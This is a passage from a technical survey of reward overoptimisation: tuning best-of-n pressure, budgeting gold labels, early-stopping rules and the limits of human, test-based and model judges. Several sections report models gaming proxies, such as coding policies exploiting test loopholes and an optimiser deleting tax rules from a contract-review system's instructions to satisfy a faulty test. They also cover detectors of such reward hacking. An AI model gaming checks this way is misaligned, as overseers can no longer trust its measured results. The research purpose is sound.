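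Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service with a million requests a day would produce 100 failures daily. The bound also applies only to the policy that wrote the labelled outputs. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.08 nats made a failure ten thousand times as common, so a clean result at one stage of training is weak evidence about the next. It makes sense to use these labels on the policy that the developer intends to release.

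### How many turns the curve can have

The turning point is easier to find if there is only one. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give conditions that they believe guarantee a single turning point. They describe each output by its proxy rank u, the share of the reference policy's outputs that score lower on the proxy. They consider selection methods with one parameter, such as n in best-of-n, that controls optimisation pressure.

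A method has to meet two conditions. For any two settings of the parameter, the probability density at the stronger setting divided by the density at the weaker one must increase with u. The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the parameter must increase with u as well. Best-of-n, whose density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, satisfies both. If the gold reward is also bounded, Khalaf and colleagues conclude that its average either moves in one direction as pressure grows or has exactly one peak or trough. That leaves four shapes, which depend on how the gold reward changes with proxy rank at the two ends:

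| Shape | At the lowest ranks | At the highest ranks | As pressure grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Gold reward rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Gold reward falls |

As stated, the theorem is too strong, and a small example refutes it. Suppose an output is good if its proxy rank is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a good output is

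0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The figure is 40% for one draw, 61% for 3, 5% for 45 and 99% for 5,000, so the curve has both a peak and a trough. The proof wrongly applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with the parameter.

Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the best-of-n curve has no more turns than the curve of gold reward against proxy rank. If the gold reward rises with rank and then falls once, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak. But a developer can't assume the gold reward has this shape, and needs gold labels across the ranks to check.

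### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues turn their analysis into an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing the amount of pressure. For best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Sample outputs from the reference policy, score them with the proxy and convert each score to a rank u between 0 and 1.
2. Attach a gold score r(u) to each output.
3. Write the average gold reward of best-of-n as the integral of r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹, treat n as a continuous number and set the derivative to zero. This gives the equation ∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.
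4. Replace the integral with a sum over the labelled outputs, solve for n numerically and round to a whole number.

The factor (1 + n log u) is positive for ranks u above roughly 1 − 1/n and negative below. The equation therefore compares the gold reward in the top 1/n of ranks with the gold reward in the lower ranks, and more draws help as long as the reward in the top ranks is sufficiently higher.

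In one of their tests, the gold reward was proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the best outputs were at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy. The average gold reward is 0.19 for one draw, peaks at 0.68 for 12 or 13 draws and falls to 0.32 for 80. HedgeTune found the peak exactly. Here too, such precision matters little, since 6 or 25 draws would still give about 0.60.

When the curve has several turns, the equation has several solutions, and some of them are troughs. In the counterexample above, n = 45 solves it and is the worst choice available. A developer can avoid choosing a trough by plotting the whole curve from the same labels.

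HedgeTune's main limitation, as Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge, is that it needs gold scores for a one-time calibration. They suggest getting these from a language-model judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for routine use. Cheap judges can make a labeling budget go further, but they are proxies too. A single calibration may not be enough if the proxy, the reference policy or the mix of prompts changes, because any of these changes can alter how gold reward varies with proxy rank.

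In their largest experiment, a reward model called AlpacaRM supplied gold scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million responses in all. At one minute per response, people would have needed 168,000 hours to score them. The proxies were small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% label noise. Overoptimisation was more pronounced with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. In some runs the gold reward fell from the second draw onwards, so the best choice was not to select. The experiment is good evidence that the method works when gold scores are plentiful, but it didn't test how well the method works with a few hundred human labels.

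### Aiming the labels

Labeling outputs at random wastes most of the money. Best-of-n takes its winner from the top 1/n of outputs by proxy score 63% of the time, but only about one random output in n falls in that range. At n = 1,000, a developer would need about 100,000 random labels to get 100 there. Proxy scores cost much less than labels, so the developer can instead score 100,000 outputs and buy labels only for the top 100.

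A developer can estimate the average gold reward of best-of-n by reweighting random labels, but it takes about n²/(2n − 1) of them to match the precision of one label on an actual best-of-n winner. This ratio is roughly n/2 and equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n. At n = 1,000, a developer would need about 785,000 random labels to match the precision of 1,570 labels on best-of-n winners.

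Best-of-n has another advantage, which is that labels are reusable. Suppose the developer draws N outputs for a prompt and sorts them from lowest to highest proxy score. If best-of-n picks n of these at random, the output in position i wins with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. Multiplying each gold score by this probability and adding up gives an unbiased estimate for any n up to N. The formula appears in *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) adopts it because drawing new answers for every n is wasteful, and *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applies it to yes-or-no verdicts on generated images. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that samples from the reference policy are enough to estimate both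 the gold reward and the KL divergence of best-of-n.

Most of the pool does not need labels. With N = 100 and n = 10, the 30 highest-scoring outputs account for 98% of the total weight, and their share grows with n. Thirty labels per prompt therefore cover almost all the weight for every n from 10 to 100. At n = 100, however, only the top output for each prompt has any weight, so precision depends on how many prompts the developer labels.

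A pool can't support conclusions about best-of-n when n is larger than the pool. Gui and colleagues show that a proxy fault confined to the top fraction δ of ranks changes the average gold reward of best-of-n by at most nδ times the reward's range. A fault in the top 0.01% can change the average by at most 1% of the range for best-of-100, but by up to 63% for best-of-10,000. They conclude that a rising curve never rules out a later fall, however smooth the curve is.

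Real faults can show up even in small pools. Gui and colleagues used public data with 32 outputs per prompt to test 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task. They used labels from half of each task's data to choose a maximum n and the other half to check the choice. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top eighth of outputs by proxy score was worse than average. One reward model did best at n = 2 and had lost 6 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, made results worse from the second draw. Limiting n raised accuracy by about 9 points over best-of-32 in the six faulty combinations, but by less than 1 point on average over all 65. An ordinary measure of how well the proxy ranks outputs predicted the faults almost as well as labels from the top of the range did.

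Reinforcement learning allows much less reuse, because each checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) generates outputs that the reference policy may almost never produce. The developer could reweight old labels by how much more likely each output has become, but a label on a reference-policy output then counts for at most e⁻ᴷᴸ of a fresh one, or about 1/22,000 at 10 nats. In practice each checkpoint needs its own labels, so testing ten checkpoints with 1,570 labels each takes 15,700.

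### Hedging with softer selection

A developer can select less aggressively instead of choosing n carefully. In soft best-of-n, the developer draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score), so an output with a greatly inflated score isn't picked every time. At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

In the AlpacaRM experiments, a well-chosen λ let soft best-of-n reach best-of-n's highest gold reward and stay near it as n increased. But choosing λ also takes gold labels, and the calculation is less reliable than for best-of-n because, Khalaf and colleagues say, their guarantee about turning points does not extend to soft best-of-n and simple estimators became numerically unstable. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. For a given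 average proxy rank, it moves at most 0.007 nats further from the reference policy than the theoretical minimum. This uses KL more efficiently but does not reduce the need for calibration.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether one hedging strength could work for different kinds of proxy error in robotics. The study used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a physics simulator predicted their results and scored them for safety and progress. The accurate simulator supplied the gold reward. The researchers made imperfect proxies by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects, or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

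Across 60 tasks, the robot completed 43.8% safely without selection. Choosing the best of 75 raised this to 49.8% with the accurate simulator and to 47.0% on average with the faulty ones. The researchers then tried four strengths of soft selection, where a higher number means sharper selection:

| Error in the proxy | Safe completion, best of 75 | Safe completion, soft selection | Strength used |
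|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 2 |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 16 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 8 |

No single strength was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of error, so the developer would need to know how the proxy is wrong before choosing how much to hedge. The differences are also uncertain. For yes-or-no outcomes near 50%, s is about 0.5, so by the formula above, detecting a gap of 4.3 points takes about 2,100 episodes at each setting. Khattar and colleagues ran 600, though running the same tasks at every setting should reduce the number needed somewhat.

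They also used the accurate simulator to recalibrate the score's weights on safety and progress. On tasks held out from the calibration, this raised safe completion from 52.3% to 53.9% when the simulated arm was too strong, but lowered it from 54.2% to 48.8% when the arm was too weak. Each of these calibrations used only three tasks, which may have been too few to represent the rest. With noisy object positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and both safe completions and violations increased.

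Softer selection also can't remove a danger that the proxy misses entirely. In a subset of 40 tasks with noisy object positions, the researchers discarded every action that the proxy predicted to be unsafe and picked the highest-scoring one left. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161.

### How many labels are worth buying

So far the desired precision has been given. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose it when every observation costs money. In their simplest model, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options whose average rewards it doesn't know. It earns the reward either way, but sees it only after paying a fixed cost c. The aim is to minimise the total regret:

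regret = Σ (μ* − Rₜ + c Qₜ)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the learner chooses to see that reward and 0 otherwise. For a developer, the options could be checkpoints or values of n, and each round could be one use of the system.

The best strategy is to observe true labels for a while and then stop for good. After skipping an observation, the learner has the same information in the next round but fewer rounds left to benefit from a new label, so observing still isn't worthwhile.

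A rough calculation shows how long to keep buying labels. Suppose two options differ by Δ, each label costs c, and the developer will use the system T times. Telling the options apart takes about 1/Δ² labels, at a total cost of c/Δ². Choosing the worse option loses TΔ. These two amounts are equal when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), which is the worst gap to face. At that gap, regret grows as T^(2/3), compared with T^(1/2) when labels are free. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) includes paid observations among the problems with this T^(2/3) growth, in a version where the learner can also pay to see the results of options it did not choose.

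At this hardest gap, the number of labels worth buying is about (T/c)^(2/3), leaving out constants, where T is the number of uses and c is the cost of a label. If a label costs the equivalent of 10 standard deviations of gold reward on one use, about 2,200 labels are worth buying for a million uses. For ten times as many uses, only 4.6 times as many labels are worth buying.

A rule that evaluates labels one at a time can stop too early, because one more label rarely changes which option looks best and the rule will often value it at zero. Krueger and colleagues estimate how many consecutive labels it would take to change the ranking, and continue if the total cost of those labels is small compared with the expected loss from committing now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across high and low costs.

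Labels are also worthless when they can't change a decision. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a long corridor that ends in a fork. The learner has to walk the corridor either way, so only the rewards beyond the fork are worth observing. By the same reasoning, a developer should not collect more labels for a checkpoint that is already clearly worse than another.

For simplicity, the model assumes that rewards arrive immediately and that the learner can observe only the action it has just taken. Later work changes parts of this model. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, connect the problem to planning under uncertainty about the environment. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) lets the learner see some context before each choice and buy several observations at once.

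The same accounting applies to rare failures. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean labels, which cost 300,000 at a price of 10 each. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 failures over a million uses, so avoiding them would repay the cost of the labels only if each failure did harm equal to at least 3,000 times the standard deviation of an ordinary gold score.

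## Early stopping: deciding when to quit

At each checkpoint in a training run, a developer has to decide whether to continue, without knowing how further training will change the gold reward. One approach is to assume a limit on the proxy's error and stop as soon as an error of that size could make further training harmful. The other is to keep measuring the gold reward and stop once it has fallen.

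### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from an assumed limit on the proxy's error. They consider an agent with finitely many states and actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, so a policy is a point in a space with one dimension for each pair of state and action.

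Many points in this space match no policy, because an agent can't leave a state more often than it enters it. The points that do match a policy form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that never choose at random.

A reward function also has one number for every pair of state and action, so it is a direction in the same space. A policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency times the matching reward. Moving the point in the reward's direction raises the total fastest, and moving it at right angles to that direction leaves the total unchanged. The angle between the proxy's and the gold reward's directions therefore measures how much the two rewards disagree. Karwowski and colleagues measure this angle after removing any part of each direction in which no policy can move. When the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

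Training typically starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the gold reward's, the gold reward rises too. Eventually the path meets a face of the polytope and then follows that face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This turn can make the gold reward fall.

For example, suppose both rewards have length 1, the proxy points due east, and the gold reward points 40° north of east. Heading east raises the gold reward by cos 40°, or 0.77, per unit of distance. Then the path meets a face that turns it to 60° south of east. The proxy still rises by 0.5 per unit, but the path is now 100° away from the gold direction, so the gold reward falls by 0.17 per unit. If the gold reward had pointed 40° *south* of east, it would rise by 0.94 per unit after the same turn. Before the turn, the gold reward rises at the same rate in both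 cases, so no one could tell them apart using gold labels from that part of the run.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along this path. Each new face tends to turn the path further from the proxy's direction, so gold reward becomes more likely to fall as training continues. This explains the turning point using only limits on what a policy can do, without assuming noise or heavy tails.

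### The stopping rule

Let θ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the gold reward, and let φ be the angle between the path and the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the gold reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ from the path. It falls if that sum exceeds 90°, which happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. The developer should therefore stop before the first step for which

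(proxy gain) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (size of the proxy)

The size of the proxy is the length of its direction vector, which equals the proxy gain per unit of distance when no face is in the way. In the example, the rule stops the run at the face because the proxy gain drops to 0.5 there, which is below sin 40° (0.64). If θ were 10°, the developer would continue until the gain fell below 17% of its unobstructed rate.

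The rule stops before any gold reward within the angle θ can fall. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that, if the proxy gain per unit of distance only decreases, no other stopping point on the same path has a better worst case. Their pseudocode appears to have the inequality reversed, so it would continue training exactly when the proof requires stopping. The formula above uses the direction the proof requires.

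### What the guarantee costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They made proxies by mixing the gold reward with an unrelated random reward in varying proportions. The gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs, but it never fell when they applied the rule.

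Compared with training to the end, the early stopping rule lost an average of 10% of the gold reward in random environments and 44% in a grid with a cliff edge, with the other environments in between. Losses varied widely between runs. In the random environments, half of the runs lost about 0.1% or less, while a few lost almost everything.

Part of the loss is unavoidable, because in four-fifths of the runs there was no fall to prevent. But the rule often lost reward even in runs with a fall. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those runs, and it predicts that early stopping increases reward only when the fall would have been more than about a fifth of the full range of gold reward. Small falls were much more common than large ones. The line explains only 23% of the variation, but it supports their advice to use the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

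The rule also requires knowing the distance between successive policies, measured in visit frequencies. Karwowski and colleagues say that estimating these frequencies from sample runs may take a lot of resources and give noisy results. For a language model, where every partial text is a separate state, the developer would need a cruder measure of distance, and the proof wouldn't automatically cover it.

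### The angle needs gold labels too

The rule stops sooner than necessary if the developer sets θ too high, but if they set it too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the gold reward falls as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from how the developer trained the proxy and how much data they used, or directly from expert judgments of the gold reward.

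A rough calculation suggests that the direct method could need few labels. If we treat the cosine of the angle as an ordinary correlation between proxy and gold scores on randomly chosen cases, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26°. A developer who measures that correlation on 100 labelled cases can be 95% confident that the true figure is at least 0.86, so they should set θ to 30°. The rule then stops when the proxy gain falls below 50% of its unobstructed rate. With 25 labels, they should set θ to 36°, and the rule stops when the gain falls below 59% of that rate.

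However, the angle depends on rewards in every state, including those the reference policy almost never reaches, so labels on that policy's outputs are not enough. The rule requires bounding the proxy's error across everything the policy could do, which may be no easier than finding the turning point.

Karwowski and colleagues also outline a way to spread label purchases over the run. When the rule would stop training, the developer buys more information about the gold reward, uses it to improve the proxy and reduce θ, and continues. The advantage is that the developer pays for labels only when the remaining uncertainty could change whether to continue. They prove that this process ends at the best policy for the gold reward, provided that enough information can make θ as small as necessary, but they did not test it with human labels.

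### Waiting for a decline

Stopping on a measured decline requires no assumption about the proxy's error. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple version for cloud platforms where many customers train models on shared processors. The platform evaluates each model at regular intervals on a downstream test outside its training reward. If the score falls k times in a row (2 by default), the platform ends the run, frees the processors and keeps the best checkpoint.

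The evidence comes entirely from simulation. Zhang and colleagues generated 200 training jobs at a time, most of them reinforcement learning against a reward model. In 60% of the reinforcement-learning jobs, the downstream score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.1 to 0.3. In the rest, it kept rising. With an evaluation after every 15% of the run, the rule caught 99% of the overoptimised runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped at 65% of the planned length ended about two-thirds of the healthy runs.

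The results depend on how noisy the evaluations are. The noise can be translated into gold labels by assuming that the score is a pass rate near 50%, where a standard error of σ takes 0.25/σ² labels:

| Noise in each score (σ) | Labels per evaluation | Share of stopped runs that were overoptimised | Overoptimised runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
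| 0.03 | 280 | 97% | 98% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91% | 89% | 7% |
| 0.08 | 39 | 85% | 77% | 12% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 81% | 70% | 14% |

With six evaluations of 100 labels each, a run would need 600 labels, which is feasible for many tasks. But the simulated falls are large. To get the same performance on falls a tenth as large, the developer would need a tenth of the noise, and therefore 60,000 labels per run.

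### False alarms on a plateau

The low rate of false alarms also depends on the simulated healthy runs, which rise all the way to the end. Real runs often level off. Suppose the true score is constant and the noise is independent from one evaluation to the next. A series of k declines involves k + 1 scores. All (k + 1)! orderings of these scores are equally likely, and only one of them falls at every step. The chance of k declines in a row at a given place is therefore

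1 / (k + 1)!

This is 1 in 6 for k = 2 and 1 in 24 for k = 3. Since the rule checks every stretch of the run, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of evaluations:

| k | At a given place | Within 6 evaluations | Within 10 | Within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 52% | 77% | 97% |
| 3 | 1 in 24 | 11% | 23% | 47% |
| 4 | 1 in 120 | 2% | 4% | 11% |

The default rule would stop about half of all flat runs within six evaluations, compared with the 1.5% of healthy runs that Zhang and colleagues report. Collecting more labels per evaluation doesn't help, because on a flat stretch every ordering of the scores is equally likely, however small the noise. A false alarm on a permanent plateau does little harm and saves computing time, but if the gold reward would have started rising again, stopping loses that later gain.

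A larger k reduces false alarms but needs more evaluations after the peak. In the simulation, the rule stopped 93 jobs with k = 2, 57 with k = 3 and only 2 with k = 4, because evaluating every 15% leaves only about two or three evaluations after a typical peak. Evaluating every 5% instead raised the share of computing time saved from 10% to 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent evaluation can save more computing time than it uses, but they count only processor time. If people supply the scores, evaluating three times as often also triples the cost of scoring.

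The counter also ignores the size of each change. At k = 2, two consecutive drops of a tenth of a point trigger the rule, but a ten-point drop followed by a one-point recovery and another ten-point drop does not. Zhang and colleagues mention a more sophisticated alternative, change-point detection, a family of statistical methods for finding where a series changes its behaviour. They chose the counter because operators can easily understand it. They acknowledge that they have not tried the rule on records of real training runs, and that noise correlated between evaluations would probably cause more false alarms.

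### Stopping on labels the method is supposed to lack

An earlier experiment gives some idea of how much a well-chosen stopping point can help. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The weak models' labels were the proxy, and the correct answers were the gold labels.

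When the gap between the two models was large, the strong model often improved and then got worse during its first pass through the training data, because it had started to learn the weak model's mistakes. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples after seeing them repeatedly.

Burns and colleagues measured success as the share of a performance gap that the strong model recovered. The gap is the difference between the weak model's accuracy and the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. On standard language tasks, stopping at the checkpoint with the highest true accuracy recovered 15 percentage points more of this gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping according to the weak labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, it recovered about 5 points more than training to the end.

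Burns and colleagues call using correct answers to choose the stopping point "cheating", because their experiment assumes that such answers are not available for training. A developer who had enough of them to do this could also train on them. The figures are best read as the most that a perfect stopping rule could have gained. The researchers also note that the best accuracies may be slightly too high because their evaluations were noisy.

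The same bias affects any rule that keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint, including EvalStop. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be 7.7 points too high on average. The developer can correct this by buying fresh labels for the chosen checkpoint.

Changing the training method can also make the stopping point matter less. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the strong model for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels. On language tasks with a large gap between the models, using correct answers instead of weak labels to choose when to stop improved results by 15 points without the extra term and by about 5 with it.

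### Warning signals without gold labels

Gold labels at every checkpoint are expensive, so researchers have looked for signs of overoptimisation in the model or the proxy alone. The cheapest sign to check is the training loss. In Zhang and colleagues' EvalStop simulations, a rule that stopped training when the loss levelled off caught only 38% of overoptimised runs and also stopped 25% of healthy ones. But they had made the loss level off at the same stage in both kinds of run, which left the rule little chance of telling them apart.

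A model's confidence in its own answers is a poor warning signal. Developers can train reasoning models without an answer key by rewarding each answer that matches the majority of the model's attempts. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that performance under this method improves at first, then deteriorates quickly. The accuracy of the majority answers drops before the sharp decline, but measuring that accuracy requires an answer key. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that the model's self-assessed reward keeps rising as its true accuracy falls. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem, which developers can notice without an answer key, but only after performance has collapsed.

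*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) found that every self-rewarding method in its experiments eventually collapsed on the validation set, and so used early stopping. The performance of Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the study, fell from the beginning, so no stopping point could have helped. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reported that the training step at which a model collapses predicts how much it will gain from reinforcement learning.

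A more promising signal comes from inside the reward model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers, keeping what helps predict human preferences and discarding as much of the rest as possible. They record how these numbers vary across the reference policy's responses. During reinforcement learning, they flag a new response if fewer than 1% of reference responses would be as far from the usual range. The share of flagged responses stays low early in training and later rises sharply if the policy is overoptimising, so a developer can use it to decide when to stop.

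Miao and colleagues had no gold scores to check this against, so they used GPT-4 to compare responses and identify overoptimised ones, telling it to look for known faults such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. The responses it identified were consistently outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. This is good evidence that the signal detects familiar faults, but weaker evidence about faults that GPT-4 would also miss. The method also depends on the special reward model, because outliers in an ordinary one did not reliably correspond to overoptimised responses.

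Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, had a better standard for comparison. They trained models to write programs, using an incomplete set of tests as the proxy and the complete set as the gold evaluator. The proxy had three deliberate loopholes. One let a program pass a test without solving the problem by returning an object that compared as equal to anything.

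At each checkpoint, the model received a fixed set of programs that passed the proxy tests but failed the complete ones. For each program, it answered whether the program was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might be exploiting them. Two other language models scored the answers. The warning signal was the share of programs for which the model did well on all three questions.

The signal predicted later cheating better than the current rate of cheating did. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of programs cheated, the cheating rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with a low signal and 37% for those with a high signal. On average, the signal crossed a threshold of 0.35 at step 124, about 40 steps before cheating became frequent. Beigi and colleagues call this threshold descriptive, but a developer would have to choose one before seeing the curves.

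For early stopping, though, the warning came too late. The share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, about 24 steps before the signal crossed its threshold, and eventually fell to 12%. Before the model cheated openly, it wrote more and more programs that passed the proxy tests without cheating but passed only part of the complete set. The model's ability to explain the loopholes, measured alone, crossed a separate threshold at about step 103, close to the peak.

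The signal can also stay high after the behaviour has improved. When Beigi and colleagues switched a cheating model to the gold reward, the cheating rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the signal barely changed. When they restored the faulty proxy, frequent cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. The signal seems to measure what the model has learned about the loopholes, so it is more useful for judging future risk than for deciding whether the current checkpoint is good.

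This method needs gold labels only once, to select the fixed collection of programs. But someone must already know the loopholes, and Beigi and colleagues tested only three. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looks for signs of cheating in a model's internal activity while it writes an answer, and finds that these signs often appear before the cheating is visible in the output. That could help a developer catch individual bad answers. But the tests used a single benchmark, and a sign that appears early in an answer may still appear late in a training run.

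Even scoring these detectors takes gold labels and some judgment. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the start of reward hacking as the first step at which both the gap between the proxy and an uncorrupted reward and the amount of shortcut behaviour exceed set thresholds. It tries 12 pairs of thresholds and takes the most common result, which five of its authors checked blind. The starting point varied greatly with the fault in the proxy. Policies learned to exploit a bias toward a certain tone or certain words early in training, and a bias toward self-praise later. A detector tuned on one kind of fault could therefore be badly timed for another.

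*SimHack* (2026) tries to forecast, before a run begins, when reward hacking will start. It uses earlier reference runs because the initial policy does not provide enough information. The same policy can start hacking at very different times under different training set-ups, and even one that rarely cheats at first may discover a loophole and exploit it quickly. The forecast is a range of likely starting times because repeated runs of the same set-up differ. This method moves the cost of labelling to the reference runs, and saves money only if they resemble the new run closely enough for one set of measurements to serve many runs.

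## Gold evaluators: who supplies the truth, and how they wear out

The label counts so far assume that gold labels are correct and that the developer can always buy more of the same kind. In practice, the labels come from people, hidden tests, a larger reward model, or a stronger language model acting as a judge. These sources differ enormously in price, are each prone to their own errors, and all become less trustworthy with reuse.

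### What each kind of evaluator costs and misses

Human raters come closest to measuring what the developer wants, but they are slow and expensive. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes tuning copies of one small model on the choices of nine reward models, then comparing the results using 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. If the votes were evenly spread, each copy received about 1,350, which is enough to detect a difference of about 5 percentage points in win rate. The experiment covers only one level of optimisation pressure, so a curve with ten levels would need over 120,000 votes.

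Expert labels are also hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on business executives' decisions, acknowledges that another group of experts would have given different numbers. Adding newer models also becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable, because the organisers would have to repeat the whole study. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists cost, delay and disagreement between annotators as reasons developers turned to model judges, especially for continuous evaluation during training.

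Hidden tests cost almost nothing to run once someone has written them, and they usually give the same result every time. Their mistakes are just as consistent, so an optimiser can learn to satisfy them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that automatically rewrote the instructions of a contract-review system. A data-processing fault had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The system correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the test counted this as an error, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the instructions. Another test required at least 50% overlap with a reference passage, so it failed correct answers that left out standard wording.

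Model judges can assess open-ended work that fixed tests can't. The 100,000 GPT-4 judgements in *JudgeLM* (2023) cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each. At five minutes per judgement, people would have needed more than 8,000 hours.

But model judges can miss serious defects. In one of Wahi's examples, a program kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually make the program crash. A model judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. In another, a code library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and the judge praised its error handling as defensive. Rewriting the judge's scoring rules over four rounds did not improve its agreement with the reference scores. Making it write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

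### What a gold model can show

Many of the curves in earlier sections use a large reward model as the gold evaluator, following Gao and colleagues. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

Such experiments cost little to run and are easy to repeat, but they compare the proxy with another model rather than with people. If both models overrate long answers, the gold score can keep rising while the answers get worse, and the measured turning point will come too late or not appear at all. If only the gold model has an odd preference, its score can fall even though the answers have not got worse.

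In mathematics, researchers can compare a gold model with the truth. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 reward models that other groups had released. They had a language model write 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and used each reward model to select the best ones. They then scored the selections twice, once with a strong reward model and once against the correct answers. To summarise each result, they defined a degree of overoptimisation:

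γ = (area between the proxy and gold curves) / (area under the gold curve)

A γ of zero means the proxy and gold curves coincide, but a high γ does not imply a turning point. If every point of proxy score brings half a point of gold reward, γ is 1 even though the gold reward never falls.

Measuring γ took more than 500,000 model outputs for each reward model. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for a small benchmark that would predict it. Each benchmark presents a reward model with right and wrong solutions to the same problem and checks whether it scores the right ones higher. They tried 16 designs with two policies, one specialised in mathematics and one general. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark score explains, for five of the designs:

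| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Specialised policy: gold model | Specialised policy: true answers | General policy: gold model | General policy: true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 without preference tuning | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One solution in three styles | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
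| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

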